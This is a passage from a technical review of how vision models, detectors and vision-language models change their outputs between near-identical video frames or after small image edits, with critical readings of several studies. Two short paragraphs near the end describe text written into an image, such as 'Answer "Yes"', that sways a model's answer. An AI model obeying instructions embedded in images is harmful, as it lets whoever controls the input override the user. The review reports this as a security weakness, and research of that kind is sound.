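The paper prints the gaps after review as 14.4 and 8.9, which don't match its own accuracies.

Both accuracies rose because the reviewers removed anchors that were blurred or had the wrong label, as well as neighbours that looked different. Most of the rejected pairs seem to have been removed because their anchors were. The average number of neighbours per anchor fell from 19.8 to 19.0 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 18.5 to 18.1 in YTBB-Robust. Around the anchors they kept, the reviewers apparently rejected only about 4% of pairs in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2% in YTBB-Robust.

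Such low rejection rates may mean that frames a third of a second apart nearly always look alike to a person, or that the reviewers were lenient. The first explanation has some support, because the review removed errors mainly at the larger offsets, where real changes are most likely. The reviewers therefore seem to have been finding the frames that had really changed.

### Compression

Video files save space by storing most frames as changes to other frames. An i-frame is a complete picture, a p-frame refers back to earlier frames, and a b-frame refers to both earlier and later ones. If picture quality varies between these types, a classifier might fail on the worse ones, and a score based on the worst of twenty frames would pick out those failures. Shankar and colleagues tested the fine-tuned ResNet-152 with each type removed in turn.

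| Frames used | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Gap in points | Anchors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 1,109 |
| No i-frames | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 | 1,104 |
| No p-frames | 83.9% | 73.7% | 10.2 | 415 |
| No b-frames | 85.4% | 73.2% | 12.2 | 699 |

They concluded that compression does not account for much of the sensitivity. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. The three subsets lost 5, 694 and 410 anchors, which add up to exactly 1,109, so each anchor was evidently removed along with its own frame type. Only five anchors were therefore i-frames. Removing them could hardly have changed the result, and five is far too few to test whether classifiers are steadier on complete pictures.

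Without p-frames, the gap was 4.4 points smaller, which could be an effect of compression or of having fewer frames. P-frames make up most of the anchors and presumably most of the neighbours, so without them each remaining anchor has far fewer neighbours on which the network can fail, and the gap would shrink even if every frame were of equal quality. With only 415 anchors, chance alone can also move the gap by about three points either way. Removing the same number of frames at random would have separated the two effects.

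Other evidence makes compression an unlikely main cause. Training on images with artificial noise or JPEG compression left the gap at 15 points or more. In the experiments with motionless 3D models, detections varied even without compression.

### Frame rate and image size

The gaps were similar at the three most common frame rates, as reported above, but the accuracies differed. At 25 frames a second, the fine-tuned ResNet-152 fell from 87.3% to 73.3% on 292 videos. At 29 it fell from 87.7% to 74.9% on 383 videos, and at 30 from 78.3% to 61.7% on 313.

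Ten frames last 0.40 seconds at 25 frames a second and 0.33 seconds at 30. If the extra time mattered much, the slower videos should have had the largest gap, but the fastest of the three groups did. Those videos were also harder, with anchor accuracy about nine points lower, so the effect of frame rate can't be separated from some other difference in the footage. Because 25 to 30 is a narrow range, a better test would compare the slowest videos, at 9 frames a second, with the fastest, at 59, but only about 120 videos fall outside the three common rates. The check does show that unusual frame rates aren't producing the overall gap.

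The apparent size of objects is another possible cause. In training, engineers usually cut random pieces out of each photograph, which makes objects look larger. In testing, they shrink the whole image and take the centre, so objects look smaller than in training. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this mismatch on a range of tests, including both video sets. They ran each model at eight image sizes, from 64 to 768 pixels, and also fine-tuned it at higher resolution on photographs cropped as they would be in testing.

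These changes could substantially raise small networks' accuracy on both the anchors and the worst frames, but they didn't help larger networks. So some of the failures of small networks come from objects that appear too small, and anyone running a small classifier on video can easily try these changes. This doesn't explain the gap, though, because the larger networks didn't have this problem and because both accuracies can rise without changing the gap between them. Djolonga and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best image size for each model, which someone deploying a model on new footage couldn't do.

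### Hard classes and hard frames

The fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost accuracy across many classes in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, although lions and monkeys were especially hard. When Shankar and colleagues computed the drop for each of the 30 classes separately, the median was 14.0 points, close to the overall gap of 14.6. If a few classes had caused most of the failures, the typical class would have shown almost no drop.

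On YTBB-Robust the median drop was 6.7 points, against 8.2 overall, so the failures are a little more concentrated there. The figures for single classes are rough because they rest on few anchors. ImageNet-Vid-Robust averages 37 anchors per class, and YTBB-Robust has only four for zebras, so one failure on a zebra changes that class's score by 25 points.

The test with one fixed worst frame per anchor, the neighbour that the most models got wrong, shows whether the models fail on the same frames. If each model failed on one neighbour in twenty, independently of the other models, then any particular model would get a frame chosen for other models' errors wrong only about one time in twenty, and the gap would nearly vanish. The gap shrank but remained substantial, so the failures must overlap a good deal.

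The overlap in the networks' errors suggests that some frames contain something that many networks handle badly, perhaps a little more blur or a less typical pose. If each network's errors came only from accidents of its own training, they would fall on different frames. A sceptic could also argue that a frame that is hard for dozens of networks may be slightly harder for people too.

### Detectors find the wrong box as well as the wrong label

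A detector's predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box by more than a fixed amount. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

The detector gives each box a confidence. To score one class, researchers go through the boxes from most to least confident and track precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the average of precision over different levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and a detector's three "dog" boxes are, in order of confidence, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is about 0.83. A wrong box lowers average precision more if the detector gave it a high confidence. Mean average precision, or mAP,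 is the average over all classes, and people usually multiply it by 100.

Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, first on each anchor frame and then on the neighbouring frame where the detector did worst. They repeated the test for localisation alone, ignoring the label and scoring only whether the box was in the right place.

| Detector | Task | mAP on anchors | mAP on worst neighbours | Drop in points |
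|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Detection | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| | Localisation | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| | Localisation | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |
| | Localisation | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

The R-FCN detector ran on a smaller set of videos because it needs candidate boxes that were available only for the 2015 edition of ImageNet-Vid. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other two.

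Most of the drop in detection performance remained when labels no longer counted. One would expect localisation to be much steadier, because a detector can mislabel an object and still locate it correctly. One detector confused a fox with a sheep between two nearby frames, an understandable mistake that doesn't change where the animal is. In other examples, the box around an aeroplane or a motorcycle was wrong as well as the label.

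Switching to localisation made the drop smaller for all three detectors, by 1.0 to 5.1 points, so wrong labels do contribute to it. Shankar and colleagues' statement that the switch does not improve the drop is therefore slightly too strong. But a robot that needs only the location of an obstacle would still get unstable answers from these detectors.

A drop in mAP is harder to interpret than a drop in classification accuracy. It can come from a missed object, an extra box, or a box that shifts slightly and no longer overlaps the true one by the required amount. Such a shift may not matter to whoever uses the output, so a drop of 14 points doesn't mean that the detector stopped detecting 14% of the objects.

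Detectors also provide a test of whether learning where objects are makes labels steadier. Shankar and colleagues turned the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN into a classifier by taking the label of its most confident box. Its accuracy fell 12.2 points, from 77.6% on anchors to 65.4% on worst frames (pm-10 accuracy). The ResNet-50 fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier fell 15.1 points, but its pm-10 accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.7%. The detector's drop was smaller only because it did worse on the anchors, so training on boxes didn't produce more clips without a mistake.

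### Newer models

There appears to be no published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust or a comparable set of human-reviewed frames. The size of the gap for today's models is therefore unknown, and the 15 points measured for ResNet-50 shouldn't be used as an estimate.

Part of the reason may be that people still mostly test vision models on separate images. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of the YOLO family of object detectors, reports that most YOLO benchmarks do this, even though many of the detectors' uses involve continuous video. In 2026, *Albireo* still kept a confidently detected object on record for a few frames after the detector lost it. This suggests that flicker persists in current systems, but it gives no rate to compare with the older results.

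## Experiments with artificial shifts and edits

Between two video frames, the object moves, the light changes and the sensor adds new noise, so if the label also changes, we can't tell from the frames alone which of these was responsible. An experimenter who edits a single photograph by computer knows exactly what changed and that the object is still there. The experimenter can also repeat the same edit on thousands of images, or vary its size while holding everything else fixed. These edits are less realistic than video, because no camera produces two frames that differ only by a one-pixel shift.

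### One-pixel changes

Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and tested six networks on pairs of images made from them. They made the pairs in four ways:

- **Crop.** Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to the network's input size, typically 224 by 224 pixels. For the second image, move the square diagonally by one pixel before cutting.
- **Black border.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels and place it somewhere on a black background of 224 by 224. For the second image, move it by one pixel.
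- **Filled border.** Do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from the nearest parts of the photograph.
- **Resizing.** Leave the small picture where it is on the black background and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

A person can't see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs, but the networks often labeled them differently, as the results for the first two methods show. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply already trained networks.

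| Network | Package | Label changes, crop | Label changes, black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

The two copies of ResNet-50 have the same design and were trained on the same photographs, yet one changed its label on crops more than twice as often as the other. Details of training or image preparation can therefore matter as much as the choice of network, so a single figure for "ResNet-50" should be read with some caution.

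Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the softmax score of the top class moved. For the Keras ResNet-50 with a black border, it moved by 9 percentage points on average. That is too much for all the label changes to be harmless near-ties, in which two classes with almost equal scores swap places.

A small picture on a black background is unlike anything in the training set, which might be the only reason the networks are unstable. Azulay and Weiss addressed this objection by varying the size of the embedded picture. When it nearly filled the frame, as a training photograph would, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At around 100 pixels, the figure was about 30% for the more modern networks.

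The objection is largely correct, since most of the instability came from the unfamiliar size. Shrinking a photograph also removes detail, so some of the increase may have come from pictures that were harder to recognise.

A second experiment avoided both problems by using only ordinary crops, with no border and no shrinking. Azulay and Weiss scored each image by how closely its embedding matched those of its ten nearest training photographs. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical. Unfamiliarity therefore matters even in natural photographs. This is a concern for video, because its frames tend to look less like the photographs in ImageNet.

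### ImageNet-P and the flip probability

A pair of images gives the label only one chance to change. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a test set that is closer to video. It turns each ImageNet validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the one before. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by a pixel per frame. In others it rotates, tilts as if the camera were moving around it, changes size, gets brighter, or gradually blurs or fills with snow.

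The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the top label changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, with *f*(*i*, *j*) as the label for frame *j* of sequence *i*,

FP = 1/(*m*(*n* − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [ *f*(*i*, *j*) ≠ *f*(*i*, *j* − 1) ],

where *j* runs from 2 to *n* and the square bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. A network that labels four frames "dog, dog, wolf, dog" has changed its label at two of three steps, so its flip probability on that sequence is 2/3.

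In the two noise sequences, each frame is the original photograph with new noise added, and the formula compares it with the clean original instead of the previous frame. In real video both frames are noisy, so these scores don't estimate the effect of sensor noise from one frame to the next.

Some changes are harsher than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, the 2012 network, on the same kind of sequence. The result is the flip rate, with AlexNet at 100%, and the average over all ten kinds is the mean flip rate. ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58%, which means that its flip probability is on average 58% of AlexNet's, not that its label changes on most frames. Multiplying each flip rate by AlexNet's flip probability for that kind of sequence gives the actual probability.

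| Change | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-50 flip rate | ResNet-50 flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 30.1% | 58% | 17.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% |
| Scale | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 11.9% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Sideways shift | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Motion blur | 9.3% | 64% | 6.0% |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% |
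| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |

At 4.8% per step, a photograph that slides 30 pixels across the frame gets about one and a half label changes on average.

The formula for flip probability doesn't use the correct label, so a change from one wrong answer to another counts as much as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. The flip probability is therefore closer than pm-k accuracy to what a viewer would notice, but like any measure of flicker alone, it doesn't count errors that stay the same from frame to frame.

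Hendrycks and Dietterich also scored how far the five highest-ranked labels move up and down the list between frames. ResNet-50 was at 78% of AlexNet's level on this measure, compared with 58% for changes in the top label alone. ResNet-50's top label was much steadier than AlexNet's, but the order of the labels below it still changed a good deal.

### Shifts that a camera could make

Shifting an image leaves a gap at one edge that has to be filled. Many experiments use a wrap-around shift, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the left comes back on the right. This keeps every pixel, whereas a real camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other.

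In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated real shifts by resizing each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cropping it to a 224 by 224 window, and moving the window. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside the window at every position.

They report two scores, each computed for both the label and the embedding. Consistency is the probability that a random shift leaves the output the same. The stricter score is the share of images whose output stays the same under every allowed shift. For the embedding, they checked whether a shift changed which of about 1,300 other photographs of the same class had the most similar embedding.

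The table gives the results for one-pixel shifts. DINOv2 is an encoder, a network that produces embeddings for other software to use. Meta trained it on unlabelled images. OpenCLIP is an openly published model similar to CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images. The other two models had standard supervised training on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same nearest photograph, random shift | Same nearest photograph, worst shift |
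|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

The gap between OpenCLIP's and DINOv2's label scores may partly reflect how their labels were produced. OpenCLIP's labels came from a vote among similar training images, while DINOv2 had a classification layer trained on top of it.

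A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label 5.5% of the time. The rate was 6% for the PyTorch version in Azulay and Weiss's crop test and 4.8% for the sideways shift in ImageNet-P. The three experiments used different images and different kinds of shift, but their results are quite close, so about one in twenty is a fair estimate for this network on ordinary photographs.

The two label columns also show that the changes cluster in a small group of photographs, while most photographs were stable in every direction. A window can move by one pixel in eight directions, counting diagonals, and DINOv2's label changed on 2.4% of random shifts. If no photograph had more than one direction that changed the label, the worst-shift score would have dropped by 19 points. It dropped by only 6.5, so photographs with any such direction have about three on average.

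Larger shifts did little further harm on average, and the harm grew much more slowly than the size of the shift. When Shifman and Weiss allowed shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2's label changed on 4.1% of random shifts, less than double the rate for a single pixel.

### Why the label survives when the nearest photograph changes

After the worst one-pixel shift, DINOv2's label stayed the same for 93.5% of images, but the nearest photograph in its representation stayed the same for only 62.4%. Shifman and Weiss describe this as a significant change in the representation for about 40% of images, but the measurement supports only the weaker claim that the nearest photograph changed.

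Suppose the picture shows a golf ball, and its two most similar photographs have similarities of 0.812 and 0.811. A shift that lowers the first by 0.002 and leaves the second unchanged will swap them. The test counts this as a failure, even though the embedding has hardly moved. With 1,300 photographs of golf balls, such near-ties are probably common. The label depends on a much coarser division of the same space, in which "golf ball" may score far higher than every other class. Since all the candidates are golf balls, a swap between them doesn't cross a class boundary.

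The nearest-photograph test can detect very small movements of the embedding, but it doesn't measure how far the embedding moved. Judging whether a movement is large requires a reference, such as the usual distance between the embeddings of two unrelated pictures. Researchers have since made that comparison for models that answer questions about images, and found that small shifts move the embedding only slightly.

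The fine markings do matter to anyone who uses embeddings directly. Software that searches for similar pictures, or tries to recognise an individual animal from one frame to the next, depends on these close comparisons, so the 62.4% figure is more informative for such a system than the 93.5% figure.

In the same test, AFC, a network whose design guarantees an unchanged output under wrap-around shifts, still switched to a different nearest photograph for about 10% of images under the worst realistic shift of one pixel. This is far better than the other models' results, but the guarantee evidently doesn't fully extend to the shifts a camera makes.

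### Blur, compression and other edits

Video frames also differ in ways other than shifts. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders under nine edits, including JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, noise, fog and several kinds of blur. They applied each edit at five evenly spaced strengths and measured how far the embeddings spread out.

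Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of every version of an image. These encoders scale each embedding to length one, so the radius is 0 if all versions have the same embedding and 1 if they are spread evenly around the sphere. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for a large CLIP encoder and 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder of the same size and design. Under defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2.

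A radius of 0.084 means that no two versions of the image are more than 0.168 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.986, where 1 means identical. How stable this makes the encoder depends on how far apart it places different photographs. An encoder that places all images close together would get low radii without being usefully stable, so comparisons between CLIP and DINOv2 are less reliable than comparisons of each encoder with itself.

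Among CLIP encoders, the newer vision transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size under every edit. Larger CLIP encoders were mostly less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 encoder was more stable than the smaller one.

Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy. They used the large CLIP encoder as a zero-shot classifier, which picks the class whose name has the most similar embedding, and gave the larger DINOv2 encoder an extra classification layer. On ImageNet, these were the losses in percentage points:

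| Edit | CLIP (68.4% on originals) | DINOv2 (86.6% on originals) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur (as through frosted glass) | 9.4 | 3.7 |

The edits averaged here range from mild to strong, and a person would notice the stronger blurs. An error on a badly blurred picture isn't evidence of the same fault as an error after a one-pixel shift.

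For the milder edits, as for neighbouring video frames, average accuracy hides changes that cancel out. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) report results for a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Across 27,944 shifted images, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, although nearly 5% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) makes the same objection to accuracy as a measure of stability, so its benchmark, VisFlip, groups images by whether the original prediction changes.

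### Small changes of viewpoint

In video, the far side of an object often comes into view, as when an animal turns or a camera moves around a chair. Shifting or blurring an image cannot reproduce this. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied these changes in viewpoint with nine vision models and two image collections. One has computer renderings of 8,200 household objects at five-degree intervals. The other has 1.5 million frames from videos that people took while walking around real objects.

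For each view, they averaged the cosine distance between its embedding and those of the neighbouring views. A high average means that a small camera movement changes the embedding a lot. For each model, they called the 3% of views with the highest averages unstable. Every model therefore has the same share of unstable views, so the study can show what those views look like but not which model has the most.

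Some views are accidental, meaning that the camera happens to line up with the object and hide its shape. A painting seen exactly from the side, for example, is a thin line. Others are unfamiliar, such as a cushion from an odd angle or a real object that appears upside down. The models' accidental views overlapped moderately. For an average pair of models, 52% of the views that were accidental for at least one were accidental for both. For unfamiliar views, the overlap was only 12%. The researchers' explanation is that geometry determines which views are accidental, whereas which views are unfamiliar depends on each model's training.

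Accuracy was lower from unfamiliar and accidental views than from stable ones. On the real objects, CLIP as a zero-shot classifier named 78.6% correctly from stable views, 68.5% from unfamiliar ones and 48.4% from accidental ones. DINOv2 with an extra trained layer named 98.9%, 84.0% and 77.5% correctly, respectively.

Errors on accidental views are partly excusable. A painting seen edge-on is a thin line that a person might not recognise either, and turning it by five degrees reveals more of it, so its embedding should change. Errors on unfamiliar views are closer to flicker, since a mattress seen from the front is still plainly a mattress, even though a model may classify it as a closed laptop.

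### Models that answer questions about images

Many people now use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers test their stability by asking questions with a few possible answers and checking whether the answer changes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 560 images with questions from NaturalBench, a benchmark that is easy for people and hard for models. They shifted each image sideways by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, moving the pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer on 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini. With so few images, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

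A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time and Gemini's 7% of the time. Among images where at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer, more than three did on average. DINOv2's label changes were also concentrated in a minority of images.

Those seem to be images on which the model is unsure. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a wider set of edits that included rotation and added text. The model answered 79% of questions correctly overall and 88% of those where no edit changed its answer, which implies about 56% for the rest, barely better than guessing between two options. Confidence and stability were also strongly correlated. But not every changed answer came from a near-tie. When they shifted a picture of butterflies by a few pixels, the probability of "yes" swung widely instead of staying near one half.

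Three features of the experiment make the 19% harder to interpret. Wrap-around puts a strip of the scene on the wrong side, which may occasionally matter to the question. Hosted models can also answer identical requests differently, and repeating the unshifted image eight times would show how much of the 7–8% comes from that. Finally, models resize images before processing them. LLaVA-1.5 works at a width of 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to about 5 pixels. This may partly explain why LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, changed its answer on only 11% of images.

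Rosenfeld and colleagues also report that at least one edit changed GPT-4o's answer on 93% of images. Nearly all of that figure comes from a single edit, which writes a phrase such as *Answer "Yes"* across the picture. The model's tendency to follow text inside an image is a security problem, but it has nothing to do with flicker.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but the weakness remains. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, from September 2026, found that subtle changes in exposure can alter the final answers of frontier models. It didn't test changes in position, so it doesn't show whether the rate for small shifts has gone up or down.

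Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wani and colleagues tested eight models from three families, Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision, on the multiple-choice questions of SEED-Bench. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer on 23% of images for the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and on 36% for the 12-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model was more accurate. The larger LLaVA model was also less stable than the smaller one. Across all edits, at least one of its answers changed on 26% of images, compared with 20% for the smaller model.

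Part of this may be because the smallest models are so inaccurate. The small LLaVA model was right on 33% of questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A change to the picture can hardly disrupt a model that mostly fails to understand it. But low accuracy can't explain everything, because the middle-sized Qwen model was less stable than the small one (48% against 38%), and both were well above guessing.

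Shifting or rotating a picture could also change the correct answer to some questions, such as what is on the left. Wani and colleagues therefore tried edits that leave everything in its place, on 100 images from another collection. Blur changed the small Qwen model's answer 8% of the time and JPEG compression 7.4%, similar to the 6% for shifts on SEED-Bench. Brightness and contrast edits changed it less than 2% of the time. Even an edit that changes one answer in fifty produces many examples across a large benchmark, so this result is consistent with the finding about exposure in frontier models.

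### Same answer, different representation

If a model's answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have processed both pictures in nearly the same way, or its internal state may have moved a long way without crossing the boundary to another answer. The second kind of stability would be fragile. Wani and colleagues looked for it by recording the vectors in each model's last layer before and during its answer.

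They compared how far a vector moved with the average distance between the vectors of two unrelated images. The nearest-photograph test lacks this comparison. For the small Qwen model, sideways shifts moved the vector by 4% of that distance on average, and rotation by 30 degrees moved it by 9%. Writing an instruction such as "Answer is B" on the picture moved it by 78%, although the model changed its answer only 19% of the time.

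There are reasons to discount the 78% as evidence of hidden instability. It comes from vectors averaged over the words of a freely written answer, which change with the wording even if the meaning stays the same. The same measurement gives about 18% in the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Adding writing to a picture also changes what the picture shows, so a model that can read should represent the writing, even when it correctly doesn't follow it.

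For the small changes that resemble flicker, the evidence suggests the opposite. Shifts barely moved the vectors, yet they changed about 6% of the answers. In those cases, it is more likely that the picture was already close to a boundary than that the model's internal state moved far. The size of the movement also has some effect, since Rosenfeld and colleagues report that edits which changed an answer produced somewhat larger internal movements, on average, than edits which didn't.

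A model can also give stable answers because it isn't using the picture. *VisualFLIP* (2026) tests for this with pairs of images that differ by a small edit that should change the answer, such as a change in the number of objects the question asks about. A model that repeats its old answer has failed to use the evidence, but it could still do well on a stability test alone. A model is much less likely to pass both tests by accident, because it has to keep its answer after one small edit and change it after another.

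### What edited photographs leave out

Shifting an image by one pixel in software moves every pixel value over one place without changing it, so a sharp edge stays sharp. In real video, objects move by fractions of a pixel and the sensor measures the light again for each frame, so an edge that is sharp in one frame may be spread over two pixels in the next.

Real changes also happen together. When a dog turns its head, it also moves, blurs and catches the light differently. Adding the separate flip probabilities for shift, blur and brightness won't give the rate for all three together. The combined rate may be lower than the sum if all three affect the same few uncertain images, or it could be higher if the combination flips predictions that no single change would flip.

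The edits also don't show how often each change occurs in real video. ImageNet-P gives brightness and snow equal weight, but an indoor camera records many brightness changes and no snow. Converting a flip probability of 4.8% per pixel of movement into a rate per second requires knowing how fast things move in the footage, and the rate would be very different for a parked car and a passing cyclist.

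Nearly all these experiments start with photographs, which are closer to the training data than video frames are, and one-pixel shifts affected predictions most on the least typical images. The rates measured on edited photographs are therefore more likely to be too low for ordinary video than too high, at least for changes of the same size. Only tests on real footage can confirm this, and the models that do well on edited photographs may not be the ones that do well on video.

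## Why the output jumps when the image barely moves

A small change in the image changes the label only if it changes which class has the highest raw score. Let *s*₁ be the score of the top class in one frame and *s*₂ the score of the runner-up. The difference *s*₁ − *s*₂ is the margin. If the two scores change by *d*₁ and *d*₂ in the next frame, the runner-up overtakes the top class exactly when

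*d*₂ − *d*₁ > *s*₁ − *s*₂.

The same condition holds for every other class, with its own score in place of *s*₂. So a label can change because the margin was narrow or because the scores changed a lot. A narrow margin means the network's confidence was already low. A large change in the scores is more surprising, because it means the network magnified a tiny difference between two images.

The softmax shares determine the margin, since *s*₁ − *s*₂ = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂). Shares of 0.41 and 0.40 give a margin of 0.025, and shares of 0.95 and 0.03 give 3.5.

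### Are the changes only near-ties?

In the one-pixel crop test, Azulay and Weiss found that the top class's softmax share moved by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the PyTorch VGG16, 4.0 for ResNet-50 and 4.5 for DenseNet-121. With a black border, it moved by 6.0, 8.6 and 7.9 points, respectively. If the runner-up gains everything the top class loses, a 4-point drop closes an 8-point gap.

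The outputs do move, but this doesn't show that large movements cause most of the label changes, because the average also includes images whose label stayed the same. Softmax also turns the same change in raw scores into a larger change in output when the network is unsure. With two classes, reducing the score difference by 1 lowers an output of 0.99 to 0.97, but lowers an output of 0.50 to 0.27. A better test would report the margin and the movement in raw scores for only the images whose label changed.

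In one example, Shifman and Weiss slid a 224-pixel window sideways across a photograph of a golf ball, and the probability DINOv2 gave to "golf ball" changed drastically between windows a few pixels apart.

### Keeping every second position

Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid, the feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, so does the feature map.

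ResNet-50 ends by averaging each feature map over all positions, and an average doesn't depend on where the high values are. Convolution followed by this averaging is therefore unaffected by translation, except for effects at the edges of the image. Kunihiko Fukushima made this argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, and people long assumed that it also held for later networks.

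Convolutional classifiers can change their output when the image shifts because they subsample. They repeatedly discard positions, usually by keeping every second row and column, to save computation and let later filters cover more of the picture. Azulay and Weiss put the total reduction in InceptionResNet-V2 at a factor of 60 in each direction. At that factor, the output is certain to stay the same only if the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both across and down, which is true of one shift in 3,600.

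Suppose a filter detects a dog's ear and outputs 1 where the ear is exactly centred and 0 everywhere else. The row of its feature map containing the ear sums to 1 wherever the ear is along that row. The table shows what happens if the network keeps only the values at even positions, with and without blurring the row first. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

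| | Ear at position 4 | Ear at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values at positions 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Sum over even positions | 1 | 0 |
| Values after blurring | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Sum over even positions after blurring | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without the blur, moving the ear by one pixel makes it disappear completely. This is aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely for the detail it contains. Aliasing also explains why wheels in films sometimes seem to spin backwards.

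### When subsampling does no harm

Azulay and Weiss give a condition under which the sum survives subsampling. Let *r*(*x*) be the value of a feature map at position *x*, and let *x*ᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. The map is shiftable if the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others by a fixed rule,

*r*(*x*) = Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) *r*(*x*ᵢ),

where the weight *B* depends only on the distance from each kept position. By the sampling theorem of signal processing, this is possible if the map has no detail too fine for the sampling. For a network that keeps every second position, the map must contain only waves more than four pixels long.

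If a map is shiftable, the sum over the kept positions doesn't change when the image shifts. To prove it, add up both sides over every position *x* and change the order of the sums:

Σₓ *r*(*x*) = Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ) Σₓ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) = *K* Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ).

The inner sum covers every position, so it has the same value *K* for every *x*ᵢ. The left side is the sum over the full map, which a shift doesn't change. Dividing that sum by *K* gives the sum over the kept positions, so a shift doesn't change it either.

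The blurred ear detector keeps a constant sum but is not shiftable. When the ear is at position 4, the network keeps a single value of 1/2, and reconstructing the row requires *B* to be 1 at distance zero and 1/2 at distance one. When the ear is at position 5, the network keeps two values of 1/4, and the same *B* gives 1/4 at the centre, where the true value is 1/2. The sum stays constant only because the blur puts equal total weight on even and odd positions. The individual values, which the next layer uses, still depend on where the ear is.

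### Why nonlinear layers bring the problem back

Between convolutions, networks apply a nonlinear function to each value. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, often after the network has subtracted a constant. Suppose the constant is 0.3. The kept value of 1/2 becomes 0.2 when the ear is at position 4, and both values of 1/4 become zero when it is at position 5. The two sums were equal before this step, but now they are 0.2 and 0.

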